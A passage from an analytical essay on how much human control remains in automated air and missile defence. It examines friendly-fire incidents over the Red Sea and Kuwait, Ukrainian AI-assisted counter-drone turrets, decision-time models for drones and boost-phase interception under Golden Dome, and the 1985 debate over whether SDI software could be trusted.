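The two crew members of the first Super Hornet watched the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it hit the jet. A rescue team pulled them from the sea with at most minor injuries.

The crew of the second jet, about a minute behind the first, saw the explosion and then another missile turning towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the two nearly ejected. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before falling into the sea. The Aviationist gives the distance as 100 feet (30 metres).

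Accounts differ on why the missile missed. Associated Press' *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* (2025) reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, whereas TWZ and Air Force Times describe only a near miss as seen from the cockpit. These accounts could both be true, because an SM-2 usually homes on the reflection of a radar beam from the ship in the last seconds of its flight. If the crew switched the beam off, the missile would fly on without guidance and hit the water, much as the airmen described. The difference matters for judging human control. If the ship did stop the missile, somebody on the cruiser recognised the mistake in time to use a veto after launch; if not, the second crew were lucky.

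The strike group's commanders were slower to react. At 23:25 GMT a lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly markers on a track the staff had believed to be a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The staff's watch officer took almost five minutes to give an order to hold fire. People on the *Gettysburg* ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Both missiles had left the ship by 23:26. Investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, but somebody would have had to hear about the first one, understand what had gone wrong and get an order through in about a minute, which would be hard even for an alert staff. The longer delay is harder to excuse, because the *Gettysburg* was also tracking a third friendly jet. The ship did not fire at that one, but the staff's silence left the decision entirely to a crew that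 had already fired at two friendly jets.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at countries around the Gulf. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at the Kuwaiti port of Shuaiba. At about 7 a.m. on 2 March, in daylight, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

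The US Central Command (CENTCOM) statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and says Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. Iran claimed to have shot the jets down, but General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said hostile fire had not caused the losses.

"Air defenses" can include fighters patrolling against drones as well as missiles on the ground, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* pointed out that Central Command had not said whether the weapons came from the ground or the air. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. Many people at first took the phrase to mean ground-based missiles, and on 5 March New Lines Magazine still referred to a general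 consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot was responsible, though it named no one who held that view.

NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on the newspaper's own sources, that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles at the three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), which also relies on the Journal, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on edge after the deaths at Shuaiba when their radar detected jets flying towards them.

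The fighter account has better support than the Patriot account, because two news organisations obtained it from people with access to early reports. The many outlets that repeated the Journal's story don't add confirmation. In March, Central Command declined to comment on the Kuwaiti aircraft, citing its investigation. In December 2026, CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* still described the F-15Es only as "mistakenly" shot down in Kuwait.

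Kuwaiti forces are confirmed to have shot down three US F-15Es by mistake. Officials have not publicly confirmed that a fighter pilot did it or explained why the jets were taken for enemies. They also have not said who gave permission to fire or whether the jets were answering IFF queries.

### Why it matters who fired

New Lines Magazine used the incident to warn about the risks of AI in weapons. How far the incident supports that warning depends on which account of it is correct.

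If a Patriot battery in automatic mode had fired, the losses would closely resemble the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, and would be strong evidence that armed forces had still not made automatic mode safe to use near friendly aircraft. Such a launch would also be surprising, because Patriots in the Gulf are mainly there to stop ballistic missiles, and an F-15E moves very differently from a ballistic missile.

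If the crew instead approved the shots in semi-automatic mode, people had the chance to reject the computer's classification and accepted it three times. Requiring approval would then look like a weak safeguard, and better training, displays and outside information would do more to prevent such errors than the choice of mode.

The best reports indicate that a pilot fired. If so, the case is weak evidence about automatic fire, because a person aimed and launched each missile and had options that a Patriot crew lacks, such as flying closer to look. A former US fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft, and that a jet merely flying along without answering IFF has shown no hostile intent.

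Automation could still have played a part if a controller on the ground directed the pilot towards tracks that a computer had labelled hostile, and the pilot trusted the label. The published accounts don't establish whether that happened. An inquiry would have to trace the label back to the person or system that first applied it, as Fogarty's team did with the "F-14" label on the *Vincennes*.

The former pilot's point about IFF can be put in numbers. Suppose that one in 50 fighters over Kuwait was Iranian, that Iranian jets never gave a correct reply, and that friendly jets failed to give one 5 per cent of the time. The chance that a silent jet was Iranian would be:

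0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 29 per cent

Even a silent jet would be more than twice as likely to be friendly as hostile. The numbers are invented, but friendly fighters were common. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said on 3 March that 200 fighters had taken part in the operation.

The loss of three jets together also suggests a shared cause. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to reply, all three would fail only about one time in 8,000. If there was an IFF problem, it was more likely a fault in the Kuwaiti equipment, a wrong code in all three jets or an order to fly with IFF off. The jets may also have replied correctly without anyone checking the replies.

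### The load on the crews

Central Command's statement lists Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones among the threats that morning, but gives no numbers. The nearest official figure is the Israeli military's count of more than 400 Iranian ballistic missiles by late March, or about 15 a day. Those missiles were aimed at Israel, and the count leaves out drones, so it can't show how busy a Kuwaiti crew or pilot was.

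Investigators counted more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces in the Red Sea between October 2023 and the *Gettysburg* incident 14 months later. That averages about one every two days across the fleet.

Such averages understate the difficulty, because attacks came in bursts separated by long quiet periods. They also leave out friendly aircraft. The *Gettysburg*'s crew had to distinguish incoming missiles and drones from jets returning from a strike and jets hunting the same drones. In Kuwait, drones arrived while American fighters were crossing the country on their way to and from Iran. Operators must identify friendly aircraft as well as incoming weapons, and the defenders misidentified friendly aircraft.

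### Would a shared air picture have prevented the losses?

Laird (2026) argues in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* that the Kuwait incident "would likely not have occurred" with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), the US Army's new air defence network. Laird blames separate national air pictures. If each country's operators see only their own radar tracks, a jet that one country has identified can remain unknown to another.

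That danger is real, and similar isolation contributed to the Tornado's loss in 2003. Laird also reasonably argues that separate networks waste interceptors, because two batteries may unknowingly fire at the same missile.

But Laird's account of the incident is unreliable. Laird writes that operators on the ground mistook the F-15Es for Iranian missiles and that the jets "were not hit", although Central Command had announced the loss of all three the same day. Laird also writes that IBCS has had about four decades of flight tests, but the main development contract dates only from around 2010.

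The claim is more plausible if a Patriot crew shot down the F-15Es than if an F/A-18 pilot did. A Patriot crew connected to IBCS could have seen that other radars had tracked the jets from a friendly base, which might well have stopped the crew from firing. IBCS connects radars and launchers on the ground, so it could have helped a pilot only if a controller or data link had passed on its better radar picture and the pilot had relied on it.

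Kuwait would also have needed the system. Laird puts planned production at about two battalion sets a year. Poland already has the system, and the United States wants it for Guam. Laird says about $720 million a year would quadruple production, but money spent in 2026 could not have connected Kuwait's defences by 2 March.

The *Gettysburg* was the first cruiser of its class to go through a deep modernisation that included its air defence equipment, according to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. It belonged to the same navy as the jets it fired at and had data links designed to share tracks with them. Even so, failures in those links and in IFF left two friendly aircraft marked "unknown", while others in the group had information that could have corrected the mistake.

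A simple model shows why more connections help only up to a point. Suppose that a network gives n separate chances to identify a friendly aircraft and that each fails with probability q. Suppose also that one shared fault, such as a software error in every ship's IFF, defeats all of them with probability c. The chance that the aircraft stays unidentified is:

P = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

With q at 5 per cent and c at 1 per cent, one source leaves about a 6 per cent chance of failure. Three sources reduce it to about 1 per cent, and further sources hardly reduce it because the shared fault remains. A network can increase c, since a wrong label from one member may spread to everyone else.

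IBCS would therefore probably reduce mistakes by isolated ground batteries, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have saved the F-15Es. The problem can also arise between forces of the same country. On 4 December 2026 the pilot of an American F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz, which Central Command's preliminary assessment attributed to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) notes that it was unclear whether anything had hit the F-16, and a full investigation had only just begun.

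## Automatic defence against drones

Russia launched about 63,000 attack drones and 2,100 missiles at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*. That is about 230 drones a day, and 30 for every missile. Many fly no faster than a light aircraft, so defenders may have minutes to decide whether to fire at a single drone. But drones often come in large groups, fly low enough to avoid radar, and can look like birds or the defenders' own drones.

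### Four minutes at Tower 22

At about 5:31 a.m. on 28 January 2024, an unknown object appeared on a radar screen at Tower 22, a US Army outpost in Jordan with some 350 troops. Four minutes later a drone hit the living quarters, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. If the drone flew at 185 km/h, as many Iranian-designed drones do, it was about 12 km away when it appeared.

The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's investigation, more than half of which was withheld. About 90 minutes earlier, an intelligence report had warned of a drone attack. When the object appeared, the watch team was using its camera to follow an American drone that was coming in to land. The team told investigators they had seen two objects, which they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. They could not tell from their radars whether an object was a drone.

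Earlier accounts differed from the full investigation. The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say* cited officials who said the crew had mistaken the attacker for the returning American drone. The Hill's *Drone that killed US troops in Jordan likely evaded radars* then reported an initial military assessment that the attacker had probably flown too low for the radar. The investigation is more reliable because it draws on the crew's own statements, and it suggests that the crew was distracted by the friendly drone and did not mistake the attacker for it.

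An automatic firing mode would not have saved the soldiers, because Tower 22 had no weapon for it to fire. The base's only defences against drones were electronic, and four months earlier the regional headquarters had refused its request for a system that could shoot drones down. But somebody could have told the troops to take cover. An enlisted leader rather than an officer ran the night shift, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered" to make important decisions.

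In a false alarm, 350 people would have lost only a few minutes' sleep, so the crew should have sounded the alarm for almost any unidentified object approaching the base. An automatic alarm would have been easy to justify, as Israel's sirens are.

### One drone and fifty drones

The table applies the decision-time formula to four Russian drones, using speeds from CNA's *Russia’s new jet‑powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine*. The defenders have a heavy machine gun and want to hit the drone when it is 1 km away. The bullets average 700 m/s and the system delay is 10 seconds. The assumed detection distances are 15 km for a radar and 3 km for a crew relying on a camera or its own eyes.

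| Drone | Speed | One drone, radar detection at 15 km | Each of fifty drones, radar detection at 15 km | One drone, sighting at 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-2 (propeller) | 185 km/h | 261 s | 5.2 s | 27 s |
| Geran-3 (jet) | 330 km/h | 141 s | 2.8 s | 10 s |
| Geran-4 (jet) | 500 km/h | 89 s | 1.8 s | 3 s |
| Geran-5 (jet) | 600 km/h | 73 s | 1.5 s | 0.6 s |

An operator with four minutes to assess one object can check flight plans, telephone a neighbouring unit and look at the object through a camera. If fifty drones approach together, a single operator has to divide those four minutes among them and gets about five seconds per drone, not much more than an Iron Dome crew has in a heavy barrage.

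Extra operators help a base facing fifty slow drones, which are too many for one person, but they would not give a ship more time to respond to a supersonic missile detected at the horizon. Ten operators at the base with five drones each would have 52 seconds per drone, if their displays divided the targets cleanly. A single operator could also judge the whole group at once, since fifty objects on the same course from enemy territory are probably all hostile. That would still leave time to look for an exception, such as a friendly drone or aircraft flying among them.

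The gun's speed may also limit the defence more than the operator's does. Geran-2s cross the last kilometre in 19 seconds, so if a gun needs five seconds per drone, it can fire at three or four of them in that time. Removing human approval would not help that gun much. Approval becomes the bottleneck when one person supervises many guns. American policy on autonomous weapons makes special allowance for defence against saturation attacks.

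Jet drones again leave defenders little time to react. Ukraine detected 1,500 of them in July 2026 and 3,000 in August, according to a presidential adviser quoted in The Irish Times' *Russia’s new jet-powered drones are fuelling anxiety in Ukraine* (2026). Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, argues that they are turning the war into a contest over reaction time. Ukrainian air defence units say they have a few seconds to react to a jet drone, compared with a few minutes for a propeller drone (Báo Mới's *Ukraine lần đầu dùng hệ thống súng máy kết hợp AI*, in Vietnamese). A few seconds is consistent with the table's figures for a crew that sees the drone late. A link to a distant radar would give the same crew more than a minute against a single Geran-5, so poor warning accounts for part of the time shortage.

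### Who approves the shot

According to public descriptions, several systems that armed forces fielded or tested in 2025 and 2026 divide the work between machine and operator as follows.

| System | What the machine does | Where a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Sky Sentinel, a gun turret in Ukraine | Follows the drone, calculates where to aim and turns the gun | A remote operator opens fire, though some accounts describe fully automatic fire |
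| Front-line gun turret, Ukraine | Detects and tracks the drone and calculates its path | The operator presses a button to confirm |
| Interceptor drones, Ukraine | Launches the interceptor, steers it and destroys the target | The operator finds and confirms the target |
| MADIS, a US Marine Corps vehicle system | Tracks the drone; can jam it or fire a missile or a 30 mm gun | Not stated |
| Bullfrog, a US gun mounting | Detects and tracks the drone and aims the gun | Not stated |
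| Bumblebee V2, a US interceptor drone | Identifies, tracks and rams the target | Not stated |

Sky Sentinel has attracted the most conflicting claims. Radar gives the turret a drone's rough position, its cameras find the drone, and software works out how far ahead of it to aim a heavy machine gun. Kabachynskyi wrote in *AI-Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Missiles and Drones?* that the turret does everything, including firing, "all on its own". UNITED24 Media, which published that article, later wrote that the operator "simply monitors the system". UNITED24 Media belongs to a Ukrainian state fundraising campaign that has collected money for the turrets, so it has a reason to make them sound impressive.

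BBC News Ukraine's reporters visited the turrets and their underground command post in November 2026. Their report, republished by Інше ТВ as *Як бойові лазери і приватні ППО закривають небо України від ворога* (2026), describes operators who use game controllers to direct the guns at targets on their screens and open fire. It also says that aiming is automatic and the operator only has to press one button to confirm. These descriptions don't fully agree, but in both a person fires. An analysis in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Rosja ma drony odrzutowe, a Ukraina karabin z „komputerowym okiem*, suggests that the turret may have several modes but leaves the question open. The BBC's account is the better evidence about Kyiv because its reporters saw the operators' room, but it does not rule out an automatic mode.

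The value of that approval depends on when the operator gives it. A Geran-5 crosses the last kilometre in six seconds, in which the gun can fire about 80 rounds. An operator who first looks at the target at that point can do little except agree. The Cipher Brief examines what happens in Ukraine when forces keep human approval in name but lose the conditions that make it meaningful. One option is to approve the target earlier. If radar has followed the drone for a minute, an operator can judge it at 10 km and let the machine choose when to fire. However, the machine may switch to another object after approval, as an Iron Dome interceptor reportedly did in 2021.

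Ukraine's interceptor drones appear to work in roughly this way. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced in June 2026 that a new system had completed combat trials in the Kharkiv region. According to Soha's *Ukraine phát triển hệ thống chống UAV tự động*, the system automates 95 per cent of the interception, but the operator still finds and confirms the target. OECD's *Ukraine Deploys AI-Powered Autonomous Drones to Intercept Russian Shahed UAVs* (2026) reports that the system also detects targets, but that is an AI-generated summary and Soha's account is more detailed. The 95 per cent figure is a poor measure of control, because the remaining 5 per cent includes deciding what to destroy.

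Automatic steering matters more as targets get faster. Suppose an interceptor flies at 300 km/h and its camera recognises a drone 500 metres away. If it is chasing a Geran-2 from behind, it closes the gap in about 16 seconds, which is long enough for a skilled pilot to steer it. It can't catch a Geran-5 from behind, and if it approaches one head-on, they meet in two seconds. An engineer quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's interceptor tech outpaced by Russia’s jet-powered Geran-5 drones* said that developers are now trying to intercept from the front, which is much harder. A person could still approve the target before launch.

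Fedorov described the front-line turret a month earlier, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *AI turret for drone interception deployed on front lines* (2026). More than ten units use it, and it can destroy drones that jamming cannot stop because they are controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

### What the weapons have achieved

Carmine Sky, the private company that runs the turrets in Kyiv, told the BBC that it had 17 there and that they had proved themselves. The BBC reports that such turrets have shot down dozens of drones and a few cruise missiles, though it attributes the cruise missile hits largely to luck. The air force has confirmed that turrets shot down jet drones, including Geran-5s. But Rzeczpospolita notes that Ukraine has not published how many of these drones the turrets hit, how often they missed or how much ammunition they used.

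Carmine Sky puts the turrets' effective range at 2 km, or 500 metres in fog. In CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat put it at just over one kilometre in favourable conditions and said the turrets were no panacea. His figure is probably more realistic, since the company has a service to sell. The developers estimate that 10 to 30 turrets would protect a city. With a range of 1 km, 30 turrets would cover at most 94 square kilometres, about a ninth of Kyiv, so they can guard bridges and power stations but not the whole city. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) lists short range and bad weather as weaknesses, but recommends that the Army adopt similar cheap guns.

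Ihnat also said that AI had "eliminated human error", according to The Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. No published evidence supports that. Software can misjudge a target or its range, and Patriot's software has made both kinds of error. Ukraine's overall results do not show how much the turrets contribute. President Zelensky said in late September that all the defences together were stopping 57 per cent of jet drones, and Ihnat credited most of this to fighter aircraft.

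Carmine Sky put a laser called Blysk on duty in early November. It aims at a drone up to 1 km away, locks on and burns through the body. The company says this takes a fraction of a second for a small drone and several seconds for a Shahed, the Iranian design on which the Geran-2 is based. When the BBC visited, after days of cloud and fog, Blysk had not hit any drones.

Public statements about American systems describe the automation but mostly omit how firing is approved. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) reports that the Marines chose Bullfrog in July 2026 for a pair of vehicles that otherwise rely mainly on jamming, and that the Army and Navy already use it. The maker, Allen Control Systems, claims a range of nearly half a mile (800 metres) and a cost per kill "as low as $10". At about a dollar a round, that would mean a kill with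 ten rounds, which is a best case. The low cost is still attractive when some interceptor missiles cost $4 million and a Shahed drone costs about $35,000.

The Army's Bumblebee V2 drone rams other drones instead of shooting them. DVIDS's *JIATF-401 Acquires Advanced Kinetic Counter-Drone System to Enhance Warfighter Lethality* (2026), an official announcement of a $5.2 million order, calls this a low-collateral method, although debris from both drones still falls to the ground. An opinion piece in the Columbus Free Press quotes the defence company Anduril's claim that its Lattice software "automates fire control" at "machine speed", and concludes that human approval will become a formality. That could happen, but fire control includes tracking and aiming, so the company's wording does not establish that Lattice fires without approval.

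### The Russian S-350 claim

In June 2023 Russian state media reported that an S-350 Vityaz, a medium-range missile system, had shot down Ukrainian aircraft in automatic mode. Unmanned Airspace's *Russian surface-to-air missile ‘destroys air targets using AI technology’* reports that an anonymous source spoke of several warplanes and drones, but Armada International's *How long can NATO abstain from using killer robots?*, which cites another Russian agency, mentions a single aircraft.

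Denis Manturov, a Russian deputy prime minister, told Sputnik (2023) that the Obukhov Plant, a Russian manufacturer, had announced a hit "in automatic mode for the first time in the world". Armada writes that Manturov later confirmed the news, but he was passing on the company's announcement, and every version of the claim comes from the Russian state or its arms industry. Outsiders have also had few chances to check how the system performs. TWZ's *Ukraine Appears To Have Destroyed Its First Russian S-350 Air Defense System* reported in February 2025 that the S-350 had rarely appeared in the war.

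The claim is still plausible because it is more modest than it sounds. According to the anonymous source, "automatic" meant that a person did not cancel the machine's decisions, which puts that person on the loop. Even if the story is true, the S-350 was not the first system in the world to fight in automatic mode, because Patriot crews used one in 1991.

### The comparison with Phalanx

In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, argued that drone swarms would soon be large enough to overwhelm existing defences. He wanted a system that could "positively ID the threat" and then "auto-select the right interceptor". Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* presented this as a call for defences that fire without human involvement, and compared them to the Navy's Phalanx gun, which already does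 so. The comparison and the phrase "act first, ask later" are the reporter's. Gainey spoke of identifying the threat first, and he considered additional sensors, intelligence and people more important than autonomy alone.

The speed test that Phalanx relies on would not work against slow drones, because a Geran-2 flies at about 100 knots, slower than many light aircraft. A land-based gun that fired at anything approaching at that speed would eventually fire at a private plane or a helicopter. Cameras can help distinguish drones from crewed aircraft, and Kabachynskyi reports that Sky Sentinel can tell drones from birds. Without published error rates, however, outsiders cannot judge how well this works at night or in haze.

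Firing at the right target can still hurt people on the ground. Sky Sentinel's bullets, unlike those of the land version of Phalanx, don't destroy themselves in the air, so any that miss fall back down. When a turret near the BBC's reporters began to turn, everyone nearby had to run for cover. The defence expert Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi warned in The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that the warhead of a falling drone can explode at window height.

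The expected-loss rule can include this. Let D be the average harm that bullets and debris do on the ground, whether or not the target is hostile. Firing then has the lower expected loss when:

p > (C + D)/(C + L)

Suppose a mistake would kill two people in a light aircraft (C = 2) and each shot kills 0.2 people on the ground on average (D = 0.2). If the drone would kill ten people in a block of flats (L = 10), the defenders should fire when they are more than 18 per cent sure it is hostile. If it is heading for a warehouse where it would kill 0.5 people on average (L = 0.5), they need to be 88 per cent sure. If D is greater than L, they should not fire even at a drone they are certain is hostile. For a warship alone at sea, C and D are both close to zero and L is the size of the crew, so automatic fire makes sense there. Even so, American Phalanx guns have hit two other American ships.

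The comparison suits Kyiv better than most places because Ukraine closed its skies to airliners in 2022, sirens send people indoors, and there is little doubt that a drone diving at a bridge is attacking it. The main risk in the air is to Ukraine's own pilots. Báo Mới notes that they are short of missiles and have to fly close enough to drones to use their guns, which exposes them to fire from their own side's air defences.

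American forces have already made mistakes in peacetime airspace. In February 2026 the US border agency used a military laser near El Paso, Texas, apparently against a party balloon that somebody had mistaken for a drug cartel's drone (CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*). The aviation regulator had not finished reviewing the risks and shut the airspace over the city for about eight hours (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich's *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (2026)). About two weeks later the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to the border agency (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026)). The agency had not told the Pentagon about the flight.

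Officials did not blame either mistake on automatic fire. Those who fired did not know who owned the object, and could not have learned it by deciding faster. The military later agreed to coordinate regularly with the regulator. On 25 and 26 August, an Army laser brought down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley, and officials did not at first say whether the drones were over the United States or Mexico (Corpi, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*, 2026). By 7 September the laser had downed 11 drones, and military officials told CBS News that drone activity along that part of the border had fallen by about 75 per cent (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026).

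## Golden Dome and interception from orbit

The American laser crews had to decide whether a drone over Texas was hostile without knowing who owned it. Golden Dome, the missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025, could give its operators a harder version of that problem. The plan includes satellites that would destroy nuclear missiles while their engines are still burning. About a minute after a rocket lifts off from China, a person or a machine would have to decide whether it carries a warhead or a satellite.

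Boost-phase interception means hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. The engines of current ICBMs burn for three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute. During the burn the missile is bright and still in one piece, so a single hit can stop every warhead and decoy on board. Safeguard, which intercepted warheads near the end of their flight, had to distinguish them from the debris.

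The drawback is that the missile is still close to the country that launched it. Ships and aircraft off the coast could reach some North Korean missiles in time, but not missiles from silos deep inside Russia or China. Satellites pass over those silos, but each satellite stays within range only briefly, so the defenders need a great many of them.

### What remains after detection

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) explains that clouds can hide a rising missile from infrared satellites until it is about 7 km up. A liquid-fuelled missile takes about 45 seconds to climb that high, and a solid-fuelled one, which accelerates faster, takes about 30. Computers then need another 20 seconds for the liquid-fuelled missile, or 15 for the solid-fuelled one, to estimate where it is heading. It is therefore useful to fire an interceptor only from about 65 seconds after the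 launch of a liquid-fuelled missile, or 45 seconds after that of a solid-fuelled one.

The table subtracts these delays from burn times given by the American Physical Society and by Stein and colleagues. The figure for the Chinese missile is an estimate, and the last missile is hypothetical.

| Missile | Burn time | Left for the interceptor's flight if it fires at once | Left after a 30-second decision | Interceptors needed, compared with firing at once |
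|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15, North Korea (liquid) | 289 s | 224 s | 194 s | 1.3 times |
| SS-18, Russia (liquid) | 245 s | 180 s | 150 s | 1.4 times |
| DF-31 type, China (solid) | 190 s | 145 s | 115 s | 1.6 times |
| Topol, Russia (solid) | 186 s | 141 s | 111 s | 1.6 times |
| Hwasong-18, North Korea (solid) | 170 s | 125 s | 95 s | 1.7 times |
| Fast-burning missile (solid) | 100 s | 55 s | 25 s | 4.8 times |

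The last column depends on how much area each satellite can cover. An interceptor with speed u and t seconds to fly can reach anything within a distance ut, so that area is proportional to (ut)². If t falls from 125 seconds to 95, the area shrinks by 42 per cent, and the defenders need 1.7 times as many satellites to keep one always in range. A ship's crew can do little about the radar horizon, but a government that puts interceptors in orbit can gain decision time by launching more of them.

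Giving a person time to decide whether to fire interceptors from orbit is expensive. The American Physical Society modelled interceptors that take time to reach their top speed of 4 km/s. To counter ten Hwasong-15s launched together, the United States would need about 4,000 interceptors if they fired almost automatically, and 5,500 if somebody had 30 seconds to decide. Against ten Hwasong-18s, it would need 16,000 with almost automatic firing and 36,000 with the 30 seconds. At the society's prices, which come from a 2012 study, the 1,500 extra interceptors for the Hwasong-15 would cost roughly $27 billion to $49 billion. Launches have since become much cheaper, which lowers the cost of decision time. But Stein and colleagues expect satellites in such low orbits to last about five years, so a fifth of them would need replacing every year.

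All these times are upper limits, because a missile may not need its full burn to reach a target. To protect Alaska as well as the rest of the country, the defenders would have to hit a Hwasong-18 within 145 seconds of launch, which leaves 100 seconds for the interceptor even if no time is spent deciding whether to fire. *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 conference abstract, says that a missile from the nearest Russian base could hit Seattle after burning for 150 seconds.

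Attackers can also build missiles that burn faster. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that the Soviet Union could shorten the burn to 100 seconds by accepting a smaller payload. If the decision then took 30 seconds, an interceptor travelling at 4 km/s would have to start within 100 km of the missile.

The defenders would probably get only one attempt at interception. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* reports an earlier finding by the American Physical Society that less than 170 seconds would remain after firing at a liquid-fuelled missile, and less than 120 seconds after firing at a solid-fuelled one, which is too little time for a second shot.

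Stein and colleagues also modelled a system that fires 15 seconds after launch, and infer that a recent Congressional Budget Office estimate assumed something similar. Such a system would need better sensors than those assumed above and would leave almost no time to decide. It might fire at peaceful space launches or scientific sounding rockets. An enemy could use up interceptors before an attack by regularly launching cheap, unarmed rockets with the heat signature of a real missile.

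### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The United States had already tried to solve this timing problem in the 1980s. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and the research programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars.

Congress quickly noticed that these timelines might leave no time to consult the President. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984, officials suggested that computers might have to start the defence. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the President that he was out of the decision. George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, said that he certainly had not told him. Safeguard's operators had minutes of warning in which to get the President's authorisation, but for a boost-phase defence he would have to give it before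 the attack began.

SDI's best-known space-based design was Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors that would each carry the sensors to find a missile without help from other satellites. The first phase would have had 4,600 interceptors. Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who promoted the idea, calculated in 1990 that the swarm would be cost-effective against the SS-18, but they assumed that the defenders had 600 seconds to intercept the missile.

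Stein and colleagues estimated that the SS-18's engines burn for 245 to 264 seconds. Canavan and Teller had used a longer figure that included the time the missile takes to release its warheads. If an interceptor arrived after 595 seconds, the missile would already have released nine of its ten warheads. The US government cancelled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

### Parnas and the untestable program

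David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long worked on military software, resigned in June 1985 from a panel that advised SDI on computing. He gave his reasons in eight essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He argued that even if someone could write the software, nobody could have good reason to trust it.

The software would have to recognise missiles and decoys whose behaviour the enemy controlled and could change on the day of the attack. The engineers would therefore be guessing at what the program had to do. They could not test it under realistic conditions without a nuclear war, and such a war would be over before anyone could find and repair a fault.

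Parnas gave this last point particular weight because other military software had become reliable through fixes made in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to make changes, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A program for nuclear war would have to work the first time, with "little possibility of human intervention". Spare parts would not make up for this, because they help when failures are rare, predictable and independent, and an enemy would try to cause many at once.

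Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, replied at a debate at MIT later that year. He argued that the right architecture would make the software feasible, because engineers could divide the work into a hierarchy of modules, each simple enough to build and test. Bowyer (2002), in *“Star Wars” Revisited*, summarises the debate as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it", and judges that Seitz did not refute Parnas. That seems fair. Modules would limit how far a fault can spread, but testing each one doesn't reveal how the whole system would respond to an attack that its designers had not imagined.

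When another panel member offered the space shuttle as an example of complex software that worked, Parnas answered that NASA can postpone a launch but a president cannot postpone a war. According to a press report, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*, he and some of his critics also appeared before a Senate Armed Services subcommittee to debate whether realistic testing was possible.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, disagreed with Parnas. In a draft from that summer, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In another draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), he wrote that he suspected the critics of wishful thinking.

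McCarthy was right that complexity alone doesn't rule out a proof, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may itself be flawed. In 2003, Patriot's computer classed a descending Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria, which it applied correctly, were too broad. Designers also can't write exact criteria for a decoy that the enemy has kept secret.

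A better reply to Parnas is that a defence can be useful without being trustworthy. He was judging SDI by Reagan's aim of making nuclear weapons obsolete. If the aim is only to make an attacker less confident, the defence can miss some missiles and still succeed. Bowyer notes that Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, argued in 2001 that even a defence that does not work properly would make an enemy think twice. This reply applies to software that fails to fire, but not to software that fires at the wrong rocket. The second failure matters more when people have less time to intervene.

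### Golden Dome in late 2026

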